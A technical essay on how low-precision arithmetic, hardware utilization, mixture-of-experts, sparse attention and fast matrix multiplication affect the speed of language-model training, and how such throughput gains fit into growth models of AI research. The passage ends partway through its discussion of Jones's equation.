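Developers long trained language models mostly with 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and a chip's matrix units can multiply more of them at once. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the GB200's matrix units run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and four times as fast on 4-bit numbers (six times on the GB300).

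A 4-bit number in NVFP4 or MXFP4 can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The numbers in a model cover a far wider range, so software stores a scaling factor with each small block. In NVFP4, Nvidia's format, a block has 16 numbers, and the factor scales the largest to 6. If the largest is 0.03, the factor is 0.005. A value of 0.023 then becomes 4.6 and rounds to 4, so the calculation treats it as 0.020. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. The factor takes 8 bits, or half a bit per number. MXFP4, an older format, is coarser because 32 numbers share a factor that must be a power of two.

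In a test reported in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), 4-bit training rounded small values to zero, producing about three times as many zero gradients for the weights as 16-bit training. Nvidia's recipe limits rounding errors in several ways. It rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. It also mixes neighboring values before rounding, which spreads out unusually large ones, and keeps about 15% of the layers in higher precision. These safeguards slow training. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026) found that removing the mixing and the 16-bit final layers together raised throughput by 21.2%.

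### A speedup that grows with model size

Whole training runs speed up by much less than the matrix units do, because attention and several other operations stay in 16 bits and converting to 4 bits takes time. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. Nvidia's 4-bit software raised training speed from 18,800 to 27,600 tokens per second per GPU, a 1.47× speedup. With custom kernels that fuse the conversion with neighboring operations, MXFP4 reached 37,200, or 1.98× the original speed. Hu reports this as an MFU of 86% against the chip's 16-bit peak, which would be 22% against a 4-bit peak four times as high.

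The speedup from 4-bit arithmetic depends on the width of the model. The work of converting a matrix to 4-bit grows with its number of entries, while the work of multiplication grows faster, so wide layers spend a smaller share of their time on conversion. Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet II*, timed the matrix layers of models of different sizes on a B200. They saw a speedup only at 3 billion parameters and above, reaching 2.5× at 22 billion. A lab that timed 4-bit arithmetic only on small models would miss this speedup.

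### When the penalty is a constant factor

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, made an early attempt to predict the cost in learning. They trained 465 models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and fitted the usual loss formula, with the number of parameters N replaced by an effective number:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Here P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. The cube appears because rounding affects the weights, the activations and the attention values separately. Using fewer bits therefore has an effect like that of using a smaller model.

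How much lower precision hurts learning depends on model size and the amount of training data. If a developer keeps the model small and trains it on more and more data, the lack of parameters becomes the main constraint, and the best precision rises slowly with compute. If model size and data can both grow, the best precision in the paper's fit is about 7 to 8 bits for any amount of compute. Below 4 bits, models would need more than four times as many parameters to compensate.

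The experiments rounded numbers only in the forward pass, mostly to integers, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. Better rounding methods have since changed the results. *QuEST* (2025) put the best precision at about 4 bits. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) added a second penalty for rounding in the backward pass, which acts like a loss of training data. Compared with 8-bit training, its MXFP4 method performed as if the model had 0.64 times its actual parameters and 0.94 times its actual training tokens.

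Together, these two fractions have the same effect as multiplying compute by 0.64 × 0.94 = 0.60 at any scale, so the method must run at least 1.66 times as fast as 8-bit training to break even. Castro and colleagues measured speedups of up to about 1.8× on a consumer card, which would leave a net gain of at most about 8%. If this kind of law is right, a growth model could represent the learning penalty of low precision with one constant.

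### Errors that more training does not remove

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that part of the penalty remains however large the model or dataset is. In their toy example, a single weight has an ideal value of ¼, but the number format can store only whole numbers. The loss is the squared distance from ¼. Training updates a precise copy of the weight but calculates with the rounded one. While the rounded weight is 0, the gradient pushes the copy upward until it rounds to 1, where a gradient three times as strong pushes it back. The rounded weight ends up at 1 a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 3/16. Staying at 0 would give a loss of 1/16, but more training steps only continue the oscillation.

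A permanent error takes more compute to offset as models improve, because each further reduction in loss requires more compute than the last. On the 2017-style Transformer curve fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, offsetting an error of 0.01 would take 5% more compute at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 15% at 10²² and 29% at 10²⁵. Kim and colleagues' law accordingly implies that the best precision rises with the compute budget. It predicted the loss of held-out runs with a squared error up to 11 times lower than earlier laws, though their own models had at most 0.9 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) goes further and finds that in long runs at low precision, extra data eventually makes a model worse, although larger models can train on more data before this happens.

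### Loss gaps in large runs

The penalty for 8-bit training seems small enough to ignore. Castro and colleagues treat 8-bit training as lossless, Nvidia used it as the reference for its first long 4-bit run, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly in 8 bits. But the speedups are modest. Castro and colleagues cite 13–25% for one early 8-bit method and about 40% for another.

The gaps for 4-bit training are easier to see:

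| Model | Training tokens | Loss with 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% above 8-bit |
| 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | under 1.2% above 16-bit |
| Mixture-of-experts, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.81% above 16-bit |
| Mixture-of-experts, 8 billion active | not stated | under 0.6% above 16-bit |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | under 0.4% above 16-bit, on average |

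The first row is from Nvidia's 2025 report. The next two are from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), which combined the best parts of several recipes. The last two are from *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nvidia did not train a full 16-bit version of the largest model. Instead, it switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens, which may not have been enough to undo all the effects of 4-bit training.

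The loss gap appears to shrink as models grow. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found the same trend in a series of smaller models, though some gap remained. Even a constant compute penalty would produce a shrinking loss gap, because the loss curve flattens, so this trend does not show that the penalty shrinks when measured in compute. The results are evidence against a large permanent error, at least at current model sizes.

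Training length also matters. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training looked stable at first but diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on. Running a few steps is enough to measure the speed of a new number format but gives almost no evidence of whether the format is safe for a long run.

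### A 1.5× speedup with a learning penalty

Suppose a training run takes 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic. With 4-bit arithmetic, training is 1.5 times as fast, so the same number of tokens takes 67 days, but the final loss is 0.8% higher. To find the real saving, the developer has to count the extra training the 4-bit run would need to reach the 16-bit run's loss.

In Nvidia's 2025 report, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4 ended about one percentage point further above the 16-bit loss than one trained in NVFP4, and needed 36% more tokens to match it. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.8% would take 1.36^0.8 = 1.28 times as many tokens. The run would then last 85 days, for a net speedup of 1.17×. A gap of 1.3% would eliminate the speedup.

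The same conversion can be applied to Hu's measurements:

| 4-bit recipe | Speedup | Loss above 16-bit | Extra tokens needed | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's software | 1.47× | 1.34% | 51% | 0.97× |
| The same, with the last four blocks in 16 bits | 1.44× | 0.87% | 31% | 1.10× |
| Custom MXFP4 kernels | 1.98× | 2.11% | 91% | 1.03× |

The fastest recipe here is not the best one. However, the net figures are probably too low, because the 36% comes from a run of a trillion tokens, while Hu's runs used at most 160 billion. Loss falls faster early in training, so fewer extra tokens would close the same gap in Hu's shorter runs. A developer could also close it by enlarging the model instead of only adding data.

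A faster remedy is to return to 16 bits near the end of training, which Nvidia found reduces the loss gap. If the last fifth of the tokens ran in 16 bits, the 100-day run would take 73 days, a 1.36× speedup, and much of the penalty would be gone. The practical harm may also be smaller than the loss gap implies. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and the 8-bit version scored 62.62%. The difference was larger on coding tests, where the model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit version 59.5%.

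### Transformers and recurrent networks

The earlier comparison of Transformers with LSTMs counted FLOP, not speed. An LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next, because each state depends on the previous one. During training, a Transformer has the whole text in advance and processes every position at once.

The roofline model shows how much this can matter. Take a layer 4,096 wide and a GPU that is training on eight sequences. At each position, the LSTM's recurrent step loads its weights from main memory and uses them for only eight tokens, one from each sequence. That is about 8 FLOP per byte, which limits an A100 to 5% of its peak. A Transformer layer uses the same loaded weights for every token in all eight sequences. With 1,024 tokens in each, it performs more than 1,000 FLOP per byte, far above the 156 needed to reach the peak. (The LSTM can process its inputs, as opposed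 to its previous states, for all positions together, so the limit applies to only part of its work.)

An LSTM can catch up with the Transformer's speed by training on more sequences at once, but it would need over 160 per GPU. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, a batch of 4 million tokens would then occupy only about 25 GPUs under data parallelism. The Transformer's speed advantage therefore grows with cluster size, and its FLOP advantage grows with compute. Sanderson and colleagues used published translation results to estimate the Transformer's gain at 20–50×, but their estimate also counts FLOP rather than time, so the time saved was probably larger.

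### The hardware cost of mixture-of-experts

The chips that run a mixture-of-experts model have to store all of its parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. At two bytes each, Beam's 501.3 billion parameters take up 1.0 TB, which requires 13 A100s. A dense model with 23.4 billion parameters, the number Beam uses per token, would take up 47 GB and fit on one A100.

Splitting the work among experts also makes each multiplication smaller. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, each token uses 22 of the 512 experts in a layer. If 8,192 tokens arrive together, an expert receives 352 of them on average. For an expert matrix of 2,048 by 5,120, processing 352 tokens instead of 8,192 lowers the arithmetic intensity from about 1,240 to 280 FLOP per byte. Developers can restore the intensity by gathering tokens from more GPUs, but that adds to the communication that expert parallelism already requires.

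The saving in chip time is thus the saving in FLOP multiplied by the change in utilization. If a mixture-of-experts model needed a seventh of the FLOP but MFU fell from 40% to 20%, training would take 3.5 times less chip time, not 7 times less. Both factors depend on scale. As explained earlier, the FLOP saving seems to grow with compute, while spreading experts over several servers lowers utilization. Very small models gain little because routing tokens takes a lot of time relative to the rest of their work. Developers continue to use mixture-of-experts in very large models, which suggests that it reduces chip time there by a factor well above 1.

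GPU-hour totals for whole models combine learning efficiency with speed. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours to train, compared with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance. Sanderson and colleagues use the ratio as a rough compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 11× for mixture-of-experts, while acknowledging other differences between the models. But DeepSeek-V3 also used 8-bit arithmetic, a different form of attention and different chips.

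### Sparse attention and shared keys

Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. This removes FLOP from the part of the model that grows with context length. In a layer of width d, attending to w tokens instead of all s reduces the FLOP by a factor of (6d + s)/(6d + w), using the same simplified count as before. For a model as wide as GPT-3, with w fixed at 2,048:

| Context length | Reduction in FLOP per token |
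|---|---|
| 2,048 | none |
| 32,768 | 1.4× |
| 131,072 | 2.7× |
| 1,048,576 | 14.8× |

The actual speedup is smaller if the kernel handles scattered tokens less efficiently or spends time choosing them. Sanderson and colleagues give sparse attention a CEG of 4.8–7×, but the 7× comes from the measured speedup of the attention computation alone. If attention's share of the time equals its share of the FLOP, then by Amdahl's law, making attention 7× faster would speed up the GPT-3-sized model by 2.2× with 131,072 tokens but hardly at all with 2,048.

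How much sparse attention harms learning also depends on context length. Sanderson and colleagues cite work showing that at about 32,000 tokens, denser attention is a better use of compute than a larger model with sparser attention. Their own short-context tests are hard to interpret. Sparse attention had a CEG of 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one, but its lowest loss in the larger model was 3.418, better than the baseline's 3.542, which should imply a CEG above 1.

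Multi-query attention reduces memory traffic when a trained model generates text. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache and reads them back for every new token. With GPT-3's dimensions, the cache takes up 4.7 MB per token, or 9.7 GB for 2,048 tokens and 618 GB for 131,072. Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values among all 96 heads, which makes the cache 96 times smaller. For a single sequence, the chips must also read the model's 350 GB of weights per new token, so sharing cuts total traffic by a factor of 1.03 at 2,048 tokens and 2.7 at 131,072. The benefit is larger when many sequences are served together, because they share the weights but not the cache.

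Sharing keys and values across attention heads hardly changes training speed. In the original tests, a training step took 13.0 microseconds per token with sharing and 13.2 without, and the shared version predicted text slightly worse. Many newer models share each set of keys and values among only some of the heads. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, has 2 sets for 64 query heads. DeepSeek-V3's latent attention stores a short compressed vector for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This takes some extra arithmetic but makes the cache smaller.

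### Which of these are still speed multipliers

Training in 8 bits comes closest to a pure throughput gain, because its harm to learning is negligible. Shared keys can also be treated as a throughput gain for inference if the loss in quality is small, but the speedup has to be calculated for a given context length and number of simultaneous sequences.

For 4-bit training, a net multiplier is a reasonable approximation for large models trained with a recipe proven over long runs. It doesn't suit small experiments, where there may be no speedup, and it may overstate the gain at much larger scales if Kim and colleagues are right about permanent errors.

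In the other cases, the effects on speed and learning cannot be separated. Switching from an LSTM to a Transformer, from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts, or from full to sparse attention changes the computation itself, and the benefit of each change varies between runs. If a growth model counted only the FLOP savings under "algorithms" and only the effect on utilization under "throughput", both terms would become wrong as scale changed, unless the model let both vary with scale.

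## The ceiling on utilization and the record over time

Utilization cannot exceed 100%, which limits what any throughput gain can achieve on a given set of chips. A training run with an MFU of 40% can become at most 2.5 times as fast if the developer keeps the same chips, number format and computation. In general, the limit is 1 ÷ MFU:

| Run | MFU | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, 160 million parameters, 4 H100s | about 12.5% | 8× |
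| Beam, 6,144 GB300s | 21% | 4.8× |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters, 16,384 H100s | 41% | 2.4× |
| MegaScale, 12,288 GPUs | 55% | 1.8× |

The small model has the most room to improve utilization because fixed overhead takes up much of its training time. But that room doesn't shrink steadily with size. All the Neurograf models were trained on the same four GPUs, and *Neurograf v1* reports the highest utilization at the middle sizes and a decline at 6 billion parameters.

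Learning efficiency would quickly improve by more than 2.5× at the rates forecasters usually quote. The eight-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues estimated implies 2.5× in about 11 months. Their 90% interval for the doubling time is 2 to 22 months, and even the slow end implies 2.5× in 29 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which implies 2.5× in eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is about how fast it gets cheaper to match existing capabilities, gives an expected rate of 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. A rate of 20× implies 2.5× in less than four months. These figures measure different things, but throughput gains on fixed chips could not sustain any of these rates for long.

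### Why runs stop well short of 100%

Even a single chip doing only matrix multiplication falls short of its quoted peak. The best attention kernel on the B200 reaches 71% of peak, and Dao puts ordinary matrix multiplication at about the same speed. Heavy use can also slow a chip down. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel whose scattered memory accesses pushed an Nvidia H20 to its power limit, so the clock fell from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz.

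Large runs lose more time to communication and idle pipeline stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the communication overhead of sharded data parallelism at 10–15% on 64 GPUs, and idle time at 15–25% with four pipeline stages. Combining both losses with a 71% limit for each chip gives an MFU of 45–54%. A run at 40% MFU could then speed up by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4, compared with 2.5 if 100% were possible.

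That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because good engineering hides part of these losses. MegaScale reached 65% on 256 GPUs, which would be 1.6 times the speed of a run at 40%. Bad engineering can also cause much larger losses. According to the same guide, assigning servers at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower.

Even matrix multiplication, the most heavily tuned operation, has some room for improvement. *CUDA-L2* (2025) used a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write 16-bit matrix multiplication kernels for the A100, by then a five-year-old chip. Across 1,000 matrix shapes, the kernels were 11.4% faster than Nvidia's library with automatic tuning and 22.0% faster than PyTorch's standard function.

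Developers also have reasons to accept low utilization. *EngGPT2* reports average utilization of 21% in the first training phase, on up to 512 GPUs, but only about 8% in mid-training, on 64. It attributes the drop to masking and data processing that slowed the GPUs but improved how the model trained.

### A ceiling that moves with the hardware

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates throughput work, which he calls "optimizations", from better learning algorithms, better data and longer context windows. Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who says he is not an expert on training, and he revised the post heavily after comments. He mainly argues that optimizations cannot compound indefinitely, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and numbers cannot have fewer than one bit.

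But he expects the work never to end, because each new chip and each larger cluster creates new bottlenecks. A company might train much larger models than it did a year ago at the same utilization. From outside, it would seem to have made no progress in software, although its engineers may have worked hard to keep utilization from falling.

The size of the gain therefore depends on the comparison. Byrnes expects little improvement in utilization from year to year, as hardware changes. On a fixed setup, he guesses that optimization could yield a gain of perhaps 20× over an early, careless implementation, and perhaps 3× over one that engineers had already spent months improving.

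Several commenters thought 20× was too high. One pointed out that published MFU had varied by less than a factor of two in six years, and put the gain in system efficiency at about 2×. But steady utilization across changing hardware doesn't show how much the software would improve on one unchanged machine, so the figures don't refute Byrnes's guess. He took them as support for the idea that engineers must keep improving software to stop utilization from falling. Another commenter made the stronger objection that most of a Transformer's work is large matrix multiplication, which was already fairly efficient, so a faster attention kernel couldn't speed up training by anywhere near 10×. This agrees with the earlier Amdahl's law calculations. A 20× gain would require a starting utilization of 5% or less, which is plausible for a first attempt but not for a serious training run.

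According to another comment, these gains are hard to measure because a new chip's advantage often lies in features that old software doesn't use. The speedup from using those features comes partly from the hardware and partly from the software. Low-precision arithmetic is the clearest example, since a chip has to support a short number format before software can gain much from it.

### Compute multipliers and double counting

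In his essay, Amodei uses the term "compute multipliers" for many kinds of improvement. A 2× multiplier lets a developer get the performance of a $10 million training run for $5 million. The improvement can be a change to the model's architecture or "a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware", and he adds that new hardware has the same effect. He says multipliers of about 1.2× are frequent, 2× occasional and 10× rare.

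His guess of 4× a year updates a 2020 estimate of 1.68×, which he notes left out hardware and efficiency. If the 4× includes cheaper hardware, software's share is smaller. Byrnes uses an Epoch AI figure of 30% annual growth in FLOP per dollar. Dividing 4 by 1.3 leaves about 3.1× a year for software of all kinds.

Byrnes reads the essay as implying a total gain of at least 3,000× in seven years, which he finds far too high. (A constant 4× a year would give about 16,000×.) Optimizations can't explain much of it, because raising utilization from 10% to 100% and moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic at four times the speed would together give at most 40×. He suspects some of the rest comes from counting the same gain twice.

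In Byrnes's example, Anthropic has 60% utilization and buys more chips, and communication problems then lower utilization to 40%. Its engineers bring it back to 60%. The percentages are his, and the chip numbers below are added to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Equivalent number of fully used chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
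| After the software work | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

Useful computing doubled from start to finish, but an analyst who multiplies a 2× increase in chips by a 1.5× compute multiplier gets 3×. Two consistent methods give the correct 2×. The analyst can credit the chips with the whole 2× and software with nothing, or credit the chips with the 1.33× they delivered under the old software and the engineers with 1.5×.

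Without the engineers' 1.5× gain, the company would have had a third less useful computing. But the gain made up for a loss, so it can't be added to a forecast that already assumes steady utilization on growing clusters. In Byrnes's second example, staff make a new chip's shorter number format work and cut costs by 1.3×. A forecaster who measures compute by the new chip's higher peak has already counted that saving.

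Amodei probably did not make this mistake. In the same essay, he uses the 4× figure as a trend in cost, to argue that a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 was due at about that price. Cheaper hardware and better utilization both belong in a trend of dollars per unit of performance. The error arises only when someone treats the 4× as a pure software rate and multiplies it by growth in chips or peak FLOP. Commenters also noted that Amodei offered 4× as the current rate, not as an average over seven years. Byrnes changed his wording, but replied that progress should have been easier in 2020, when researchers had tried fewer ideas. Others thought that more researchers, and perhaps help from AI, could have sped up progress since then.

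### Utilization since 2019

Published figures for large runs rose until about 2022 and have since drifted down:

| Year | Run or test | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | 512 V100s | about 23% |
| 2021 | Narayanan and colleagues, trillion-parameter test | 3,072 A100s | about 39% |
| 2022 | PaLM | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| 2022 | Trillion-parameter recomputation test | 512 A100s | 56% |
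| 2024 | MegaScale | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | about 32,000 H100s | 39% |
| 2025 | Apertus 70B | 4,096 Grace Hopper modules | about 33% |
| 2026 | EngGPT2 | up to 512 A100s | 21% |
| 2026 | Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |

The figures for PaLM and Llama 4 come from the comment on Byrnes's post. The same comment lists 30% for Megatron-LM, but that was on a single GPU. On 512 GPUs, each ran at 76% of that speed, which gives 23%. Utilization has thus varied by a factor of about 2.7 since 2019, which is somewhat more than the commenter's "less than 2x" but still small compared with the growth in compute.

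The Llama 4 figure is a 16-bit equivalent, which suggests that Meta trained the model in 8 bits. If so, its utilization against the chip's 8-bit peak was only about 20%. Hu points out that this convention can even produce a utilization above 100% for 4-bit training, because it compares the work with the chip's 16-bit peak even though the chip has a higher peak for shorter numbers.

The 2025 and 2026 figures all come from developers that release their models' weights, so utilization at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be quite different. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) still uses Meta's range for Llama 3.1 as a planning assumption to convert FLOP into GPU-hours.

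Training speed per chip has risen even as utilization has fallen. Each GB300 in Beam's run did about 16 times as much useful work per second as a V100 in the 2019 run, but its peak speed was 18 times as high.

The record supports Byrnes's view that optimization work has to be redone for new hardware, and so does the need to rewrite FlashAttention for each chip generation. Without new kernels and new ways of dividing models among chips, utilization would have fallen much further. The table can't show how much further, because nobody trains a large model on new chips with seven-year-old software for comparison.

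### Two small models on a stopwatch

The sources of progress are easier to separate in small public projects, because anyone can rerun them. Nanochat, by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips over 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73, about 600 times less.

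Byrnes suggested how the 600× might break down. The last two columns are calculated from his factors.

| Source | Factor over seven years | Factor per year | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× | 28% |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× | 25% |
| Throughput optimizations | 2.5× | 1.14× | 14% |

These are guesses that Byrnes chose to show that 600× was compatible with his argument. The chips' specifications suggest a larger role for hardware. GPT-2 took 5,376 chip-hours and nanochat takes 24, or 224 times fewer. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 990 trillion FLOP/s, eight times the TPU v3's 123 trillion, so nanochat uses about 28 times less peak computing capacity. The rest of the 600×, a factor of 21, comes from faster chips and a lower price per chip-hour. If optimizations contributed 2.5×, better data and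 learning algorithms together contributed about 11×, not 40×. The split between data and algorithms is unknown. A commenter also doubted that utilization had improved much, because TPUs of that era came closer to their peak than GPUs do.

The nanoGPT speedrun holds more things constant. Since May 2024, participants have competed to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset in the least time. They may change both the learning method and the software. The Muon optimizer was an early gain in learning efficiency. In 2024, upgrading PyTorch alone made training 9% faster, purely by increasing throughput.

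A commenter on Byrnes's post reported a trend analysis of the successive records, in which training time fell roughly as a power of the record number. The exponent was −0.80 up to about the twelfth record and −0.53 afterwards, so doubling the number of records cut training time by a factor of 1.74 at first and 1.44 later. The exponent changed when participants replaced dense attention with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for fast kernels with custom attention patterns. The switch probably raised throughput and also changed the computation itself.

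The slowdown is expected as a fixed setup approaches its limits, but it doesn't show which limit is responsible. The analysis counts records, not months or hours of work, and the records arrived very unevenly. It also pools both kinds of gain, so learning improvements may have slowed too. Participants tune everything for one very small model, so the total speedup is weak evidence of what the same changes would do for a frontier run.

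### More room in inference

Generating text uses a much smaller share of a chip's peak compute than training does. When a chip generates one sequence at a time with 16-bit numbers, it performs 2 FLOP and reads 2 bytes for each parameter, an arithmetic intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. An A100 needs 156 FLOP per byte to reach its peak, so its utilization is at most 0.6%. By the formula for training, the possible speedup would be 156×.

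Most of that room can be used only by serving many users together. If 156 sequences share each reading of the parameters, total throughput could rise up to 156-fold, but no single user gets a faster answer. Reading each sequence's stored keys and values reduces the gain, especially with long contexts.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation for a single user. A small drafter model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three on average, it reads its parameters once for every three tokens and generates text nearly three times as fast. Reflection AI built a drafter with 1.93 billion parameters for Beam. The technique helps less on a busy server, because the arithmetic units have little spare time and checking tokens that are then rejected wastes some of it.

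Prices have fallen faster than these methods alone could explain. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on most benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Byrnes cites an estimate that the cost of inference at a given quality falls about 3× a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. He attributes most of that fall to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, rather than to higher throughput. A commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump, not a continuing trend. Byrnes replied that the larger models keep improving, so a small model of a given size keeps getting a better teacher.

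### Fewer operations for the same product

The ceiling assumes that a matrix multiplication takes a fixed number of operations. An algorithm that gets the same result with fewer operations can exceed it. MFU is calculated from the standard number of operations, so such an algorithm would show up as higher utilization, possibly above 100%.

Volker Strassen found the first matrix multiplication method that needs fewer operations than the standard one in 1969. Multiplying two matrices, each cut into four blocks, normally takes eight block multiplications. Strassen's method first adds and subtracts some of the blocks, then needs only seven. Applying it again inside each block reduces 64 multiplications to 49. Repeated on smaller and smaller blocks, it multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^2.81 operations instead of n³.

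In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, and the best known upper bound in 2024 was about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Researchers outside OpenAI have re-proved the upper bound of 9/4. The lower bound rests on OpenAI's own proof, and the company says it has formalized the exponent in the proof checker Lean. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 saves a factor of n^0.75 over the ordinary method, where n is the matrix width. Each doubling of the width would multiply the saving by about 1.68, so the throughput gain would grow with the model.

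According to OpenAI's paper, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. (The Lean version covers the exponent but not this exact formula.) At a width of 4,096, the new lower bound is 67 million, compared with 69 billion for the ordinary method. By this formula, no algorithm could reduce the number of multiplications by more than 1,024× at that width.

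Nobody can get near that limit in practice. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that comes as close to the exponent 9/4 as desired, but Pass calls it "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, n^0.75 is about 1,170, so a method with a constant factor 1,170 times that of ordinary multiplication would only break even. The exponent that Pass's algorithm can approach depends on a parameter c. It is 2.37 for c = 10 and 2.26 for c = 100, and getting closer to either value requires ever larger constructions. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

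Strassen's method and its relatives give modest speedups at realistic matrix sizes. Zhu and colleagues built software that estimates whether one of them will be faster for a given matrix and chip, and otherwise uses ordinary multiplication. On 960 matrix shapes from three AI models, it was 7.5% to 17.9% faster on average than the best standard library, depending on the chip and number format. Its speed often exceeded the chip's nominal peak. In whole models, it made processing the input text before generation 11% to 18% faster.

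The extra additions cost memory traffic, so these methods pay only on large enough matrices. For square matrices and one level of Strassen's method, the condition that Zhu and colleagues derive simplifies to

n ÷ 26 > peak FLOP/s ÷ numbers read from memory per second

An H20 has a 16-bit peak of 148 trillion FLOP/s and reads 2 trillion 16-bit numbers per second, so n must exceed about 1,900. An A100 has a higher peak and less bandwidth, which raises the threshold to about 8,100. The paper's A100 tests used 32-bit numbers, for which the chip's arithmetic is much slower and the threshold much lower, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary 16-bit training. These methods are harder to use on chips with fast arithmetic relative to their memory bandwidth, and with tensor parallelism, which cuts matrices into narrower pieces.

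Low precision causes a subtler problem. The rows of an activation matrix represent different tokens, and Strassen's method adds rows together before multiplying. The unwanted contributions cancel in exact arithmetic, but 8-bit rounding can leave traces of later tokens in the results for earlier ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model. With two versions of the method that had been repaired to keep accuracy close to normal, 6% and 10% of the model's multiple-choice answers changed when the only difference was in text it should not have been able to see. With FalconGEMM, 4% to 8% changed. When two users' requests ran together, one user's text could alter the other's answer.

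The tests covered inference. Such a leak could do more harm in training, because a language model learns by predicting the tokens that would leak. Xie and colleagues avoided the leak by converting each token's values to 8-bit integers and doing all the mixing and cancelling exactly. Their method gives the same output, bit for bit, as ordinary integer multiplication. It uses 49 block multiplications instead of 64, which could make multiplication up to 1.31 times as fast, but it raised the throughput of a real serving system by only 1.2% to 5.6%.

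## What a throughput gain does in models of AI research

Growth models of AI research represent software by a single number, usually called A, and leave out chips, kernels and utilization. The effect of a throughput gain therefore depends on where A multiplies compute in the model. A faster kernel might let a developer run more AI systems as researchers, run more experiments or train a larger model, and each affects the pace of research differently.

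### Jones's equation

Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which the technology level A improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

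Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If the number of researchers, L, stays constant, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. To keep that rate steady, L has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) every time A doubles.

In AI research, better software could supply those extra researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the work, C is the compute that runs them, and A is the number of AI researchers that each unit of compute can support. Then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

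dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

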